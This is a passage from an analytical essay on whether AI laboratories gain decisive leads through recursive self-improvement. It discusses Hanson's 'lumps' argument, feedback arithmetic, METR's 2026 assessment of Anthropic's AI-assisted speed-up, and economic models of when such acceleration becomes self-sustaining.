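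That comparison favours OpenAI, because Google may also have had its model for some time before releasing it. To measure leads properly, researchers would need to know when each laboratory first had each model working. Without those dates, the public figures are better evidence of which models customers can choose from than of which laboratory has the best one.

### When AI speeds up AI research

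Past leads may be a poor guide if AI begins to improve AI. One of Hanson's readers argued that a small lump could then grow into the largest ever. Hanson replied that an advance that allows more self-improvement is a larger lump, so the reader was still claiming that AI has some unusually large lumps.

Hanson's reply works if a single insight makes self-improvement possible, but less well if many ordinary improvements do. Suppose each unit of progress helps researchers make r more units, which help them make r² more, and so on. The total is 1 ÷ (1 − r) units if r is below 1. It is 2.5 units when r is 0.6 and 10 units when r is 0.9, and it has no limit once r reaches 1. The improvement that takes r past 1 may be no larger than the one before it, as with layer 57 of Fermi's reactor. It looks enormous only in hindsight, when everything that followed is counted as part of it.

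The same reader asked how much amplification people would need to see before believing that a runaway was possible. There was little to measure in 2018, but by 2026 AI was doing much of the work in the laboratories.

### Measurements from the laboratories

Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading laboratories say AI writes most of their new code. But no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

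The share of code that AI writes can greatly exaggerate its effect on research. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast, because waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next take as long as before. Sarma and colleagues point out that the laboratories don't systematically report how much of their improvement comes from ideas that AI produced.

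The most direct estimate comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its assessment in November 2026. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. They attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, but they were much less sure of its cause than that it had occurred.

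If those central estimates are right, Anthropic without AI's help would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. The effect is large, but outsiders can't check it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in a strong result.

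METR has challenged Anthropic's claims before. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also objected that the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

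### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Faster progress with AI's help isn't necessarily a runaway. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without more researchers, more training computation or any other outside input. In their basic model, that happens when

(effect of algorithms on further progress) + (effect of capability on progress × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

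Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first term is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, because new ideas become harder to find. Suppose it is 0.5. If 1% better algorithms also make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.6%, this feedback adds 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, for a total of 0.8. Progress then slows unless firms keep adding people or computation. Almost every technology has some feedback of this kind, so AI would be unusual only if the total passed 1.

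Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI's help with AI research could sustain an acceleration only if each extra point on the ECI, their measure of capability, made that research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so the effect is not yet strong enough.

The gap between 9% and 15% compounds with each point. If the rate of progress is proportional to research productivity, each point at 9% leaves progress about 5% slower than before, with the same people and computation. After ten points, progress would be about 40% slower. At 20% per point, it would be about 50% faster after ten points. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising recently, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

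Others think the loop is much further from that point. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that it would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of only about 1.7. The wide gap between these estimates shows how little can be concluded from the available data. In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called their calibration very loose and a first draft, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

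Even a loop that passes the threshold may weaken again. Researchers might run short of data or computation for experiments, or AI might remain poor at choosing which questions to study. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow skill at AI research from the broad abilities the rest of the economy needs. If only the narrow skill accelerates, a laboratory may pull ahead on research benchmarks without becoming much better at most other work.

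The time it takes to build each new model sets another limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless that time falls rapidly towards zero. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the previous one, any number of generations can fit into a year, but if every generation takes at least one month, at most 12 can.

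### A lead without a lump

Faster research could produce a long lead even if no single step is large. Suppose one laboratory is five ECI points ahead of its rival, and both gain 14 points a year. If AI doubles only the leader's pace, the leader will be 19 points ahead after a year, and the rival takes 16 months to gain that many points. If AI doubles both laboratories' pace, the gap stays at five points, but the rival can gain five points in about two months instead of four.

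The outcome therefore depends on whether rivals get the same help. The leading developers now sell many of their best models, so a competitor's engineers can often use them or similar ones. A developer that kept its best research model private would keep the extra speed to itself. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automation of AI research will happen almost entirely out of public view, with no single recognisable event. In that case, a lead could grow for months before it appeared in public rankings.
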